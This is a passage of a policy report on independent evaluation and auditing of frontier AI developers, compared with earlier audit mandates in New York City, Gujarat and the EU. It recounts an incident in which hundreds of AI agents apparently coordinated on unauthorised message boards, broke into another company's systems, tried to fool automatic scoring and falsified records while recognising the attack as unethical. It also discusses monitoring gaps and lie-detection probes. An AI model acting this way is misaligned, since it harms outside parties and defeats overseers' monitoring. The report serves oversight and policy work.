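However, they could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. They also could not query the main model involved, an unreleased research prototype, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. This was a serious handicap because transcripts record only what happened the first time, while an investigator who can run a model can repeat the situation with one detail changed, such as making the task solvable, and see whether the bad behaviour disappears.

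### What they could and could not establish

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on the prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. They seem to have aimed mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents joined even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

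The researchers checked whether the evidence was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each one to a transcript. From this sample, they concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many of the transcripts had small gaps.

The investigation's weakest point was its reliance on a model to read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis and spot-checked its work. That model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the attackers' point of view. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A team with six months could have read far more of the evidence without the model.

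The agreement excluded several questions that a regulator would want answered. The researchers did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, or whether its repairs would work. They also did not study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

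On those matters the public depends mostly on the company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, confirms that the prototype was for internal use only and says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company learned of the breach a week late because its monitoring had failed to alert staff. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI also admitted to missing warning signs of the kind that California's complaint alleges. These admissions make the report more believable, but the three researchers had not seen it before publication and did not check it.

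OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report. In return, the researchers could describe the general terms of the work and state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not acknowledge, and they reported that it had not. To protect intellectual property, OpenAI redacted information about how it trained and used the prototype, which the report acknowledges. An OpenAI researcher had mentioned that training taught agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board. The redacted information therefore concerns one of the likelier causes of the incident.

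### Why SB 53 required no report

California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI policy research centre.

This is because the statute defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The breach has no known casualties and did not cause the kind of mass harm that the law calls catastrophic.

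The clause on models that deceive their developers comes closest to applying. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, and the exception for tests built to provoke deception might not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking. But the falsifications the researchers found were small experiments aimed at an automatic scorer, and the clause also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. The officials' reading is defensible, but it shows how badly the definition handles near misses, since it let OpenAI decide whether to tell the state that hundreds of agents had broken into another company's computers.

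OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. In October, a White House task force then told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies also published guidance that month on preparing for incidents, but it is voluntary.

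### The offer of employee-level access

Most outside evaluators test a model shortly before its release. Such a test could not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, for example on whether monitors cover every internal use. The facts of the breach support the paper's conclusion, though Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so had an interest in reaching it.

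In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

The evaluators replied on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The published version lists more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

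- **Independence.** Developers must not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or tie any payment to its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- **Several evaluators.** Each developer should host more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and let them disclose where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The developer may redact only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
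- **Protection from retaliation.** This includes protection from lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators should be able to use the same systems, data and physical spaces as senior staff who do comparable work, and to talk to employees one-on-one.

The Hugging Face investigation would fail the access condition because the researchers could not search the data themselves. It would probably also fail the openness condition because OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information.

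Two groups have proposed how embedded evaluation could work in practice. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. Evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to raise urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. For instance, a developer might claim that its monitors alert staff within an hour if an agent leaves its sandbox. An embedded evaluator could stage an escape and time the response, which at OpenAI in July would have been about a week.

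Evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to share its assumptions, and they have more to lose by annoying it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's own AEF-1 standard ignores pending job offers and cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. The letter seems to acknowledge the limits of embedded evaluation, since it describes the practice as a complement to public disclosure and to broader access for independent researchers.

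### Who controls publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relies on two anonymous people familiar with the talks.

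*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed only secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

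Anthropic's explanation for new firms is weak. An inexperienced evaluator may well misunderstand a model, but Anthropic could correct the evaluator's errors by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply. A right to approve the report also lets the company block correct findings.

The companies' main argument is that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to rivals. This fear is reasonable, because a training method may have cost a great deal to develop and its disclosure cannot be undone. But Reuters quotes a person with experience of such dealings as saying that information the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. The redacted information about the prototype's training is an example of this overlap.

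The companies discussed two safeguards against leaks. One was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. That would protect files, but staff are unlikely to speak candidly about a safety problem in front of a company observer, and it would conflict with the letter's request for one-on-one conversations. The other was to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This seems fairer if it applies to individuals rather than whole organisations, because barring organisations would waste scarce expertise and prevent useful comparisons between companies.

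Neither safeguard settles who decides whether a passage is a trade secret. The developer knows best what would help a competitor, but it has the most to gain from hiding a bad result. Letting an outside referee read the full text and reject excessive cuts would be better than leaving the decision to either side.

### The terms agreed so far

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two days after the Reuters story, announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

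OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements with four organisations. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training by trial and reward) for behaviour that the company's own tests miss. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

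Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest staff commitment that any of the four has detailed. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models subvert the company's controls during training, testing and internal use. That is about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so if it finds nothing, readers should be able to tell whether its search was restricted.

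Evaluators who handle sensitive material must use company equipment at OpenAI's offices, according to 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看* (2026), a Chinese news report. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information. The board's safety committee can read the full reports. This is a check on managers who might want to hide a finding, though the committee is still part of the company.

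NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and stresses that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but considers Altman's pledge of 12 September unmet. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention that pledge, which shows how a company can quietly replace a demanding promise with an easier one when neither is legally binding.

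METR now has agreements with both companies, so any ban on working at two labs at once must apply to individual staff or include an exception. The European Commission's AI Office can study these first contracts as it plans its January workshop on embedded evaluators.

### California's plan to make it compulsory

Newsom had already ordered a review of California's rules. In September he named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University, who also signed the evaluators' letter. One proposal under consideration would require frontier developers to host independent third parties to verify safety frameworks and assess the companies' own evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and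 Independent Oversight* (2026).

The state's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November after consulting the four experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
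- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident and prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Independent testing during training would close the gap that the prototype exposed, and broader incident reporting could cover a breach with no casualties. But mandatory testing for "all AI companies" would, read literally, apply to thousands of small firms, and competent evaluators are already scarce. A bill would need to limit the testing duty to companies above a threshold, or set much lighter tests for small ones.

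The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation then, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also asks governments to support independent assessments.

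### How much access does an audit need?

Anyone drafting such a law has to decide what evaluators may demand. Earlier researchers mostly studied whether more access to a model helps evaluators. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective the researchers had hidden in it, while a team that could only query the model did not. Other researchers found that lie detectors with access to a model's internals did only slightly better than those without.

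*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) varies three resources together: access to the model's internals, the number of queries and computing power. It measures computing power by the size of a *probe*, a small neural network trained to do the auditor's job.

Let *ℓ* be the level of access, *n* the number of queries and *p* the size of the probe. For each combination, the researchers train probes and record the best score, *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*). They then hold one resource fixed and draw *level curves* for the other two. A level curve joins all the combinations that give the same score *c*:

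*P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*) = *c*.

The curve joins combinations of resources that produce equally good audits, as a contour line on a map joins points at the same height. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor who sees only a model's answers does as well with 1,000 queries as one who sees a layer of its internals does with 200. Both combinations lie on the same curve, so 800 extra queries make up for the missing layer. Two resources are "fungible" when more of one can replace some of the other without making the audit worse. If the curve runs parallel to the axis for queries, extra queries don't improve the audit.

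A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, and those between the input and output are called hidden layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answer. The next level adds a raw score or word probabilities, and each level after that adds one more hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output.

| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
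|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor wants to know | The gap between two groups in the model's average prediction | Whether the developer has swapped in the model's answer to some other input | Whether the model is lying |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
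| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing | Access | The hidden layer nearest the output |

For fairness, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers already contain the necessary information.

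The results were very different for detecting manipulated answers. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only the model's predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model. A developer can easily fake a plausible answer but would find it harder to fake the internal calculations behind it.

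For lies, nearly all the benefit of internal access came from the hidden layer nearest the output. That layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Queries could replace part of this access. Without hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the score by about 0.17, to 0.90. But with one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. How well transcripts replaced hidden layers also depended on the model. For Mistral's model, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers, so a rule based on tests of one model might suit another badly.

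The result for lies suggests a compromise, because a company could let an auditor read one layer without handing over the weights. But with the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, the probes for two models fell to about chance, and more access made the results worse. The training lies came from models instructed to deceive, so the probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction. An auditor looking for a model that lies without being told to would also face unfamiliar lies.

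All the audits are simulations. The classifiers take only five inputs each, and the lies come from a benchmark in which the researchers know which replies are false, as real auditors seldom do. The charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so the scores are better than a typical run would produce. A different auditing method might achieve more with the same resources, though. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks cannot represent all audits, and none of the three measures whether a model can help build a weapon or escape its controls.

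Legislators therefore can't use these numbers to decide how many queries to guarantee. The method is more useful, because it shows that a right of access may be worth little without enough queries and computing power. The researchers who visited OpenAI had this problem. For their second and third visits, the company raised the limit on how fast they could use its models, and they called the change very helpful for working through the evidence. They had to ask for it, and OpenAI could have refused. The framework could also cover time, company records and training data, which this study did not vary but which greatly affected what the Hugging Face investigation could find.

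## Earlier audit mandates and their measured results

It is too early to measure the effects of compulsory outside audits on frontier models, since the first American mandate, in Illinois, starts in 2028. But governments have long required outside audits in other fields, and researchers have studied the results of three such schemes: New York City's for automated hiring tools, the Indian state of Gujarat's for polluting factories, and the EU's for large online platforms. All three began with the arrangement Illinois has chosen, in which the audited company picks and pays its auditor.

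| | New York City | Gujarat, original scheme | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Highly polluting plants | Very large online platforms and search engines |
| What the auditor checks | The share of applicants of each sex and race who get through | Pollutants in waste water and smoke | Compliance with the Digital Services Act |
| Pass mark | None | A legal limit for each pollutant | Partly set by the platforms |
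| Who gets the report | The public, in summary | The state regulator | Regulators and the public |

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bans employers from using software to score or sort job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell applicants about the software.

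The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for the employer or the vendor, or hold a financial interest in either. The rules do not address an auditor's interest in being hired again the next year.

The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. For each group of applicants, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

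The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of a tool that screens résumés. The tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants have the highest rate of any racial group, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

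American employment regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not adopt this or any other threshold. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law, though it might well be breaking others.

Auditors must also calculate the ratio for combinations of sex and race, and some of these groups are tiny. In the city's example, 7 of 17 Native American women go forward, which gives a ratio of 0.79 against white men. If one more went forward, the ratio would be 0.90. The rules therefore let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary explains the omission and still gives the group's size and selection rate. This prevents people from reading too much into chance, but the audit may then reveal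 little about the smallest minorities.

The rules include a formula, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the auditor or a standards body still has to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

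In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits a few months after enforcement began. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about any audits the students had missed. Most of the employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

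The study found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rule, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

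Suppose two employers buy the same software and let its score count for 40% of the decision. The first gives 30% to an interview and 30% to references, so the software has the most weight and the law applies. The second gives 45% to the interview and 15% to references, so the law doesn't apply. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge its conclusion.

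Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". A missing audit could mean the employer uses no such tool, has decided its tool falls outside the law, has never heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, or has an audit and is hiding it. Only 26 employers answered the researchers' follow-up survey, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

In the audits that employers published, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken its report down before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

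Selective publication could easily produce this pattern. For example, 100 employers might get audits in which half of the tools do badly. If 40 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, and one of the 50 with bad results does, the public sees 41 audits, 40 of them clean.

Hiding a bad audit can also cost an employer less than publishing it. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a poor ratio on the employer's own website would be useful evidence for plaintiffs.

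The American laws on frontier models avoid part of this problem because they use computing power and revenue to define who is covered, so a developer can't escape them by describing its decisions differently. The exception for similar models in the EU's Code of Practice is closer to New York's law, because the developer decides whether the exception applies. The regulator at least learns why an evaluation is missing, but the public may not, as in New York.

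### One problem found, or seventeen

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025, and judged the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Relying on complaints already suited this law poorly, because rejected applicants can't tell whether software caused the rejection, let alone whether the software needed an audit.

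The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. A closer look might clear some of them, but the gap is too large for differences of opinion to explain. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

This finding matters for laws like Illinois's, which rely on an official to read the audit reports and act on them. Even a good auditor's report gives little protection if the office receiving it lacks the expertise to see what is wrong with it.

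The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview people and watch demonstrations of the tools. It has since become more aggressive in general. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, attributes this to more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission.

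The city does not appear to have amended Local Law 144 itself in 2026. Tougher enforcement can catch missing paperwork. But to check an employer's claim that the law doesn't cover its tool, the department would have to find out how managers use the scores, and the promised interviews and demonstrations could help.

Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Employers have published few audits and chose which ones to publish, so researchers can't track bias over time. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using tools covered by the law for jobs in New York City. That may count as a success for the law, although human recruiters can also be biased, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters' decisions.

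### Gujarat: checking the auditors

Nobody could check the accuracy of the New York audits on any scale, but researchers could check the Gujarat audits because a second team can sample the same chimney.

Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. The written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

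In practice, plants shopped around for a convenient result. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but the average plant paid only about 24,000 (roughly $480), so many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half of the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules:

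- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

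The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same checks at a sample of these plants. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without looking too good.

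Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 6%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better firms. Their honesty depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would check their reports.

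### Cleaner water, but few more plants within the limits

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary from plant to plant). Most of the fall was in water pollution. The estimated fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations, which made an honest report much riskier for a very dirty plant than for a slightly dirty one. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced a closure warning or the loss of their electricity in under 10% of cases,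 compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

The estimate for emissions is less solid than the one for false reports. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the fall in emissions to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. They also estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these numbers "far from definitive".

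### The parts that nobody can separate

Each plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment of auditors, the central fund, the repeat measurements or the bonus for accuracy. With 473 plants, the researchers had too few to test each part separately. The results therefore support the package as a whole, although people often cite them as proof that companies should not choose or pay their auditors.

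When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, after a year of gradual decline. This suggests that the bonus helped, although everyone under the new rules got it at once, so something else that changed at that time could explain the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges checked one of their readings there. Higher income alone probably did not make auditors honest, because audit firms that earned the higher fee at some plants kept misreporting at others.

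Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the reform to depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central fund doesn't prevent leniency if plants can still choose their auditor. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can take the higher fee and a bribe as well. Repeat measurements do less good if auditors can still win contracts by being known as lenient.

The Gujarat experiment tested four parts together, so its result may not hold for laws that adopt only one. The Massachusetts Senate's text would create public or pooled funding for evaluators but let the developer choose among them, and the experiment did not measure the effect of pooled funding alone. Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act ban audit fees that depend on the findings, which stops a developer from paying directly for a favorable report, but the developer can still rehire an auditor who writes one. Legislators who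 want to rely on the Gujarat result would have to copy all four parts or accept that the effect of a partial version is unknown.

### From chimneys to models

The conflict of interest in Gujarat also exists in AI, but the remedy is harder to apply to AI. The colleges could catch a false reading because two competent teams sampling the same wastewater should get similar numbers, and because the law set a limit to compare them with.

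Some AI evaluations can be checked by repeating them. If an evaluator reports that a chatbot answered 64% of 400 chemistry questions correctly, another team can put the same questions to the same version and see whether the score is about the same. A regulator could easily check a random fifth of such results if the developer kept that version available.

Red-teaming has no such true value. Two good teams can attack the same model for two weeks and find different flaws without either having done anything wrong. If their pay depended on agreement, as it did in Gujarat, each team would do best by trying the attacks the other was likely to try, and a team might lose its bonus for finding an unusual new jailbreak.

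A regulator might get round this by planting known flaws in test copies of a model and rewarding evaluators for the share they find. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the authority secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports the change. AI researchers have already done much the same by hiding an objective in a model and asking teams to find it. The planted flaws might be easier to find than real ones, or just different, so a good score would not prove that an evaluator could find everything that matters, but the test would still expose evaluators that barely looked.

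Another difference is that frontier AI has only a handful of developers, while Gujarat's regulator had hundreds of plants and several dozen audit firms to match at random. Auditors are also less interchangeable in AI, since an expert on biological viruses can't stand in for an expert on computer networks. An official could still take the choice of auditor away from the developer by drawing lots among the two or three qualified teams for each kind of risk. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, and auditors would surely need that time to learn a frontier developer's systems.

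The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who did the repeat measurements might eventually have colluded with the auditors. That danger is probably greater in AI evaluation, a small field where most people know one another.

The emissions results may be the most relevant to the laws on frontier models. Plants cut emissions mainly when accurate reports revealed pollution that the regulator already punished. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. In Illinois, where unfavorable audit findings carry no penalty of their own, better auditors could produce more accurate reports without making any model safer.

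### The EU's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act took effect for the largest online services before the AI Act applied to anyone. These services are platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to elections or children. Each must also hire an independent auditor once a year to check its compliance with the Act.

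The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to Article 37 as reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). With any opinion other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a platform's duty to implement these recommendations, although the Act also lets the platform explain why it rejects one and propose an alternative.

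The first reports came out in November 2024 and covered 19 services. Of these, 18 received negative reports, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Auditors were evidently willing to report that a client who paid them had broken the law.

Negative audit opinions should be interpreted cautiously, because an audit covers dozens of duties and failing one is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 40 duties and an independent 95% chance of meeting each, it would have about a 13% chance of meeting them all (0.95^40). An auditor can therefore issue a negative opinion over a minor failing without upsetting the client much, especially when every competitor has received one too.

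Auditors were far more favorable on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are the closest to what frontier AI laws require. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that most opinions on these duties were positive or positive with comments. Only X, formerly Twitter, received any negative opinions.

The auditors checked whether platforms had a documented process for assessing risks, whether they had linked each risk to a measure against it, and whether their paperwork met the formal requirements of the Digital Services Act (DSA). A platform could pass all three checks and still have a recommendation system that harms teenagers. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) adds that platforms defined some of the compliance benchmarks themselves.

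Auditors also had trouble with duties that look more concrete. Zornetta (2026) studied how the 19 first-round reports handled the Act's transparency rules and found "significant challenges" in verifying what platforms disclose. Methods and technical depth varied considerably between audits. This makes it risky to compare two platforms by their auditors' opinions, because a positive opinion might reflect either a safer platform or a less thorough audit.

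These results support the case for a standard written by someone other than the client. New York's rules specify a formula, so anyone with the data can check an auditor's calculations, even though the law doesn't require any particular result. In Gujarat, the legal limits made it possible to prove that auditors were lying. The EU's auditors had neither a formula nor a legal limit for systemic risk, so they checked documents instead. An Illinois auditor with only the developer's own framework to apply will be in much the same position.

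### When the auditor gives no opinion

Auditors declined to reach a conclusion (issued a "disclaimer") on four providers' systemic risk duties because the European Commission was already investigating those providers for possible breaches of the same duties.

An auditor has understandable reasons not to give an opinion on matters under investigation, since the opinion could prejudice the case or look foolish a year later. But the public then loses an outside opinion on the services that most worry the regulator. Auditors can still give opinions during an investigation, as X's auditor did when it gave negative ones.

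The same thing could happen with AI developers. OpenAI is already facing questions from the Commission and a lawsuit from California, and an auditor might avoid any subject that either case involves. A law could prevent this by requiring auditors to publish the evidence they gathered even when they decline to draw a conclusion from it.

The disclaimers also show that the Commission began investigating without waiting for the audits. A negative opinion triggers recommendations and a response from the platform, but only the Commission can impose a fine, and it must build its own case.

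A second round of audits has followed. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 21 platforms and two search engines. Such comparisons can show whether audit opinions are becoming more or less favorable, but not whether they are correct. To check that, the Commission would have to pay a second team to repeat a random share of the auditors' work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

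## Whether outside testing moves responsibility away from the developer

Even an accurate audit could do harm if it made the company less careful. People who warn that outside testing shifts responsibility may mean that the developer's legal liability shrinks, that the evaluator becomes liable as well, or that people in the company feel less responsible and take less care. Each can happen without the others. A developer could stay fully liable in court while its engineers become less careful, and a court could make an evaluator pay without reducing what the developer owes.

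### A passed audit is evidence, seldom a defence

Many American lawsuits over a harmful chatbot would rest on negligence. The plaintiff has to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the injury.

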